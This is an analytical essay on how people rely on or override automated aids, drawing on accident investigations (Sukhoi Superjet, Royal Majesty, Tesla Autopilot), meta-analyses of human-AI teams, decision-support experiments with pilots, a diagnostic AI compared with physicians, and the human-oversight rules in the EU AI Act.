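On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet flew into Mount Salak in Indonesia during a demonstration flight for potential customers, killing all 45 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Committee's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) describes a clear case of disuse. Thirty-eight seconds before impact, the terrain warning system issued a warning to pull up, followed by six warnings to avoid terrain. Ten seconds after the first warning, the captain switched the system off and suggested its database might be at fault.

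Cloud probably hid the mountain, and the chart on board had little information about the terrain. About two minutes earlier, the captain had shown a guest in the cockpit the terrain display, which covered the area ahead of the aircraft. The aircraft was then heading north-east over flat land, and the guest remarked that it was flat. An air traffic controller had also cleared the crew to descend to 6,000 feet, although the minimum safe altitude for the sector was 6,900 feet. The captain may have taken this as further evidence that there were no mountains nearby.

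The Indonesian investigators tested the warning system in a simulator. It worked correctly, and pilots could still avoid the mountain if they acted within 24 seconds of the first warning. The captain therefore had another 14 seconds after switching the system off. In the simulator, switching it off also removed the red area marking dangerous terrain from both pilots' screens. The captain switched it off because he doubted the warning, and so lost the best evidence that might have corrected his doubts.

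Even if the pilot had been 95% sure that the database was wrong, he would not have been justified in ignoring the warning. An unnecessary climb would have used some fuel and perhaps embarrassed him in front of customers, but not climbing would still have carried a 5% chance of killing 45 people. The Patriot crew faced a harder choice, because firing at a friendly aircraft was as irreversible as failing to stop a real missile. A level of reliability that justifies a climb can therefore be too low to justify firing a missile.

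The National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that the crew disregarded the warning because they were unaware of the mountains. It also found that a long conversation unrelated to the flight had distracted them, so they did not notice that the aircraft had stopped circling and was flying straight. The controller, who was handling 14 aircraft without an assistant, received no warning from the radar system.

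### Accidents as a biased sample

Investigators study these cases because they ended badly. On each of the four days before his fatal crash, including the morning he sent the message to his friend, the Tesla driver had played the same game on his way to work with Autopilot on. To estimate the risk of relying on automation this way, researchers would need to know how often drivers do so without harm.

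Judging an aid's effect also requires knowing what happens without it. In the three years before a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier in Mountain View, other vehicles had hit the same barrier at least five times. In the most recent of those crashes, 11 days before the Tesla's, a Toyota driver survived an impact at more than 75 mph. That crash destroyed the cushioning device in front of the concrete, and the authorities had not replaced it when the Tesla crashed. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if they had. The driver's reliance on Autopilot was therefore one of several conditions that made the crash fatal.

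Overreliance is even harder to separate from other causes in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB found that the driver was impaired by alcohol, and possibly by cannabis, and had probably been using a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. But an intoxicated driver using a phone might have hit the stopped cars even without BlueCruise. To determine whether the system made the crash more likely, investigators would need crash rates for similar drivers with and without it, which an investigation of one crash cannot provide.

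Knowing the outcome can also make warning signs look plainer to investigators than they were, much as it can lead users to blame good advice for a bad result. A radio call before the Royal Majesty grounding could easily be judged this way. Nearly two hours before the ship grounded, fishermen radioed a cruise ship at a position close to the Royal Majesty's true one. The NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not answer, because the position was about 17 miles from where he believed he was, the call did not sound urgent, and the fishermen were mostly speaking Portuguese.

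But the officer's belief about his position was itself in question. If it excused him for ignoring the radio call, it might seem to excuse him for ignoring the red lights too. One way to judge such evidence without hindsight is to ask how likely it would have been on a ship that was on course. Suppose, using invented figures, that an officer starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that his ship is on course. In clear weather, an officer on course fails to see an expected buoy one time in ten and sees unfamiliar red lights one time in 50. If the missing buoy and the red lights are independent signs, and both are almost certain when the ship is far off course, together they reduce the odds to 2 to 1, so he should think there is a one in three chance that he is off course. An officer could make such estimates before knowing how the voyage ended.

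A similar calculation can test whether the crew should have compared the two receivers every hour. If the ship spent half its time at sea, that would have meant about 15,000 checks over three and a half years. Preventing one $7 million accident would have made each check worth about $460. This figure is probably much too high, because the ship was chosen for having had an accident. But if only one in 100 similar ships had such an accident in that time, each check would still have been worth about $4.60. A one-minute check costs about $1 if the officer's time is worth $60 an hour, so hourly checks would still have been worthwhile.

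Investigators must also rely partly on testimony from people who have reason to defend themselves. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he had compared the positions shown by the two receivers at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. The NTSB found no sign that the second receiver was faulty and concluded that the crew had not been deliberately cross-checking the two.

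### Failures nobody would have staged

Despite these limits, accident reports can reveal failures that an experimenter would be unlikely to think of. The Royal Majesty's receiver and autopilot came from different manufacturers. When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it marked its data as invalid but continued to send positions. The autopilot's designers had expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions, so they had not programmed the autopilot to check for the mark. A laboratory test of either device alone could have missed this mismatch.

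A single accident proves that such a failure is possible, which is sometimes all a designer needs to know. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone turns them off, and navigation systems that compare readings from independent receivers and warn the crew when they disagree. On a ship that already has two receivers, this comparison could prevent a very expensive accident without adding to the officers' work.

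The loss of the Tornado also involved equipment that failed without its users knowing. The ground crew tested the aircraft's identification system before the engines started and found it working, but there was no firm evidence that it responded to any signal during the flight. After the inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended modifying the system so that every type of failure would trigger a cockpit warning. He also recommended that every crew test the system with a controller after take-off.

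## How to divide decisions between person and aid

The officers on the Royal Majesty, the Tesla driver and the Patriot crew all had to catch a machine's mistakes. A designer can give people a different job, such as deciding only the cases that are hard for the machine. Whether that is better depends partly on how well people do when they have the final say over a machine's advice.

### Teams compared with their better member

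*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The table breaks down the second comparison.

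| Results included | Team against the better of the two (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so the gain there is uncertain, but those tasks did go reliably better than decisions.

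Whether the person or the aid was more accurate alone made the biggest difference to whether the two together did better than either alone. In one set of experiments, people used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

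Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This may be true, but even without that difference in judgment, the contingent criterion model can produce a gain when the person is stronger than the aid and a loss when the aid is stronger. Suppose a user gives the aid too little weight, always adjusting her criterion half as far as she should. If her d' is 2 and the aid's is 1, she is right 85.5% of the time with the aid and 84.1% without it. If the sensitivities are swapped, she is right 82.3% of the time with the aid, while the aid alone is right 84.1% of the time.

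A newer synthesis covers generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers, and the agents will keep adding new papers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so teams have not clearly become worse. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

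Teams in the newer synthesis did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is an association, and tasks that are easy to split may also be easier for teams in other ways. In the older synthesis, only three of the 106 experiments fixed in advance who would do which part. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it could easily have been chance.

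### How much of the task to automate

Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a task a machine does. It rises as the machine takes over later stages of the task, or more of the work within a stage. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment through an automatic pump.

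In a second paper from 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They measured how consistently performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1. While the automation worked, people generally did better with more of it (0.51, from 16 experiments). When it broke down and they had to do the task by hand, people who had used more automation generally did worse (−0.34, from nine experiments). They also tended to have a poorer grasp of the situation (−0.29).

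The trade-off looked sharpest between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action. In six experiments that compared the two, the correlation was 0.68 in routine use and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues therefore recommend that people keep some part in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over. However, the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, including the one by Manzey and colleagues described earlier.

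These figures measure how consistent an effect is, but a designer choosing a degree of automation also needs to know the sizes of the gain and the loss. For example, if more automation gains 1 point on each routine case and loses 50 on each breakdown, it is worth having when fewer than about one case in 50 is a breakdown.

An aid can also give wrong advice instead of breaking down, and the harm then depends on whether it recommends an action or only provides information. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft with an aid that gave information about each aircraft's status, recommended an action, or did both. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military targeting task. When a usually reliable aid made an error, people's decisions suffered more if it had recommended a choice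 than if it had only organised the information. This is probably because people who receive only information still have to work out what to do, and may notice an inconsistency as they do so.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 experiments reasonably, but they doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers should draw design principles from studies of complex work itself. Only three of the 18 experiments tested experts, which gives their objection some support. The objection weakens any general rule about the best degree of automation, but it gives less reason to doubt that people can lose track of a task they no longer do, which accident investigators have also found.

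### Setting an alarm for the team

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed an alarm and the person who responds to it as a single detection system. Designers usually choose the criterion that gives the alarm alone the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this criterion is not the best for the alarm and the person together, and that designers should take the person's workload into account.

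The three alarm settings from the first section illustrate this. Of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a threat. An officer opens the bags that set off the alarm, in random order, until she runs out of time. If a bag she opens contains a threat, she finds it. The last three columns show how many threats she finds.

| Criterion for an alarm | Alarms | Time for 2,000 bags | Time for 600 bags | Time for 150 bags |
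|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,782 | 99 | 33 | 8 |
| Middle | 590 | 95 | 95 | 24 |
| High | 149 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The best setting for the alarm depends on how many bags the officer has time for. The middle setting is best only if she has time for about 600. With more time she should have the low criterion, and with much less time the high one. A designer who looked only at the alarm might choose the middle setting regardless, because it makes the hit rate and the correct rejection rate equal.

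The setting also limits what the officer can achieve by working harder. With the high criterion, 20 threats never set off the alarm, and she will miss them however carefully she checks the other bags.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes an aid for pathologists, made by Lindvall and colleagues, that deliberately uses a low criterion. It directs the pathologist to areas of an image that may contain a tumour, without classifying them. Because the program seldom misses a tumour, a pathologist who finds none in these areas can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. This works only if she has time to examine every suggested area properly.

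### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Another arrangement lets the aid decide some cases outright and a person decide the rest. Suppose an aid reports high confidence on 80% of cases and is right on 95% of those, but it is right on only 60% of the others. A person is right on 75% of cases of either kind. The aid alone has an accuracy of

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

If the person decides the uncertain cases, accuracy rises to

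0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91

The person does a fifth of the work and does not have to spot the aid's errors, because the confidence scores already identify the cases where errors are common.

There is little reason to show her the aid's answer on those cases. If they are yes-or-no decisions and her errors are independent of the aid's, even perfect use of its answer would raise her accuracy on them only from 75% to 76%. If she always followed it, her accuracy would fall to 60%.

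How well this division works depends on the confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that well-calibrated scores are often hard to achieve and that models can give wrong answers with high confidence scores. The table shows how different failures in the scores affect the example.

| Confidence scores | Aid alone | Person decides the uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Work as intended | 88% | 91% |
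| Mark half of the uncertain cases as confident | 88% | 89.5% |
| Are unrelated to accuracy | 88% | 85.4% |
| Stay high although accuracy on those cases has fallen to 70% | 68% | 71% |

In the last row, the person would do better to decide every case herself, since she would be right 75% of the time. But she can't know this, because she never sees the cases that have started to go wrong.

To guard against such a failure, the person can check the aid's answers in a random sample of the confident cases against what turned out to be true. About 14 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If she can check the answers only against her own opinion, which is wrong a quarter of the time, she needs about 85 cases.

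The person must also be more accurate than the aid on the cases she receives. Cases that are hard for the aid are often hard for people too. If she is right on only 55% of the uncertain cases, overall accuracy falls to 87%, slightly below the aid's own.

The Swedish mammogram trial used a more cautious version of this arrangement, in which at least one radiologist still read every image.

### Support without a verdict

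An aid can also help a person with a hard case without proposing an answer. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that a recommendation makes people reason backwards from the proposed answer to the evidence, which adds to the work of deciding. Airline pilots said in interviews that they would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected questioning its advice case by case, because this would burden them more than the advice would help.

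The same thesis's experiments with laypeople support this concern. People used AI advice less appropriately on harder decisions. In one experiment, explanations reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy but became less effective as decisions got harder. People may therefore find recommendations hardest to check when they most need help.

Zhang and colleagues tested an alternative with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In each of three scenarios, the pilots had to choose an airport for an unplanned landing. A tablet program listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and other data. One version recommended up to three airports after the emergency began. Another made no recommendations but, throughout the flight, highlighted possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway. A third combined the two, and a fourth only listed the data.

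In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The program favoured Hanover but did not account for the many other Hamburg-bound planes that would also divert there. Pilots knew that the program used only the information in its table. The next table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic.

| Version of the program | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
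|---|---|
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlighted problems | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |
| Data only | 1 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and plain data was statistically reliable, so the experiment does not show that highlights are safer than recommendations. Highlights can also push people towards a particular answer. The program marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots found this hard to ignore even though they thought the runway was safe.

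Recommendations did not clearly save time compared with highlights. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with plain data. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both highlights and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, although this could have been chance (p = 0.07). Many pilots with both had already used the highlights to prepare a plan, which the recommendation then confirmed. Zhang therefore suggests introducing recommendations towards the end of the decision.

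For 30 of the 32 pilots, the greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several sources, and even the version without AI gave them this overview.

We can learn little from the experiment about how much accuracy people lose when an aid withholds good advice. In the other two scenarios, nearly all the pilots chose the airport that the program favoured, whichever version they had. If the right answer had been harder to find without a recommendation, the pilots who didn't get one might have done worse.

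### When the aid is much more accurate

Holding back advice, or letting a person overrule it, can lead to avoidable errors if the aid is much better than its user. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO with physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

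By the break-even condition, a doctor who is right on 36% of the hard cases after rejecting the system's diagnosis must be almost nine times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. Otherwise, she would make fewer errors by accepting every diagnosis. If she rejects 60% of the wrong diagnoses and 20% of the right ones, she corrects about four errors and introduces about 11 in every 100 cases, so about seven more patients end up with a wrong diagnosis than if she had accepted them all. For the emergency cases, the minimum ratio is about 4.5.

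These figures are a strong argument against asking a doctor to judge each of the system's diagnoses and act on her own opinion when she disagrees. A doctor who rarely overrules the system would avoid most of the harm, but she would be responsible for decisions she does not really make.

However, the results come from simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the physicians worked individually, without specialist teams, and that the test did not measure patient outcomes. Specialists might have come closer to matching the system on the hard cases. A real patient may also leave out a symptom or describe it badly, and a doctor who examines her may notice what is missing. This is a reason for doctors to collect and check the evidence, but not necessarily for them to make the final diagnosis.

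Others want people to keep a larger role. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) discussed earlier results from the same system and called it imperative to keep a human involved. They cited early evidence that doctors make better decisions and trust AI more when they can interpret its output. The experiments on explanations give only mixed support for the claim that decisions improve, and greater trust is useful only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

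Better evidence comes from a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models, covering over 2,100 written cases. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups did better than people or AI alone because the two made different kinds of error, which partly cancelled out. This favours combining separate opinions by a fixed rule. It is weaker support for letting one doctor accept or reject the program's diagnosis, since seeing it may lead her to repeat the program's error instead of cancelling it.

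Some reasons for keeping people involved do not depend on who is more accurate. A correct diagnosis is not enough to choose a treatment, because the choice also depends on which risks the patient is willing to take. A faulty program update can also harm more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it can affect every hospital that uses the program. Regularly checking a sample of diagnoses against later findings would probably detect such a fault sooner than individual doctors would, because each doctor sees only a few of the errors.

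Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones. The study should help show which is more accurate outside a simulation, but it will not measure how well doctors decide after seeing the system's advice. A hospital would need to know that before giving doctors the final say.

### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of many such systems, whether or not that oversight makes decisions more accurate. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Companies must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency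 to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

Awareness alone may achieve little. The students in Skitka's flight simulations knew that their aid was imperfect but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 also does not mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice. A hospital could therefore comply with the article and still lose accuracy if its doctors often overruled the aid's correct diagnoses.

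The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for the police and border authorities, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9%, but if the same resemblance misleads them both, the figure could be close to 30%. The rule also blocks more true matches. If each person independently confirms 80% of them, only 64% will pass both checks.

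None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.
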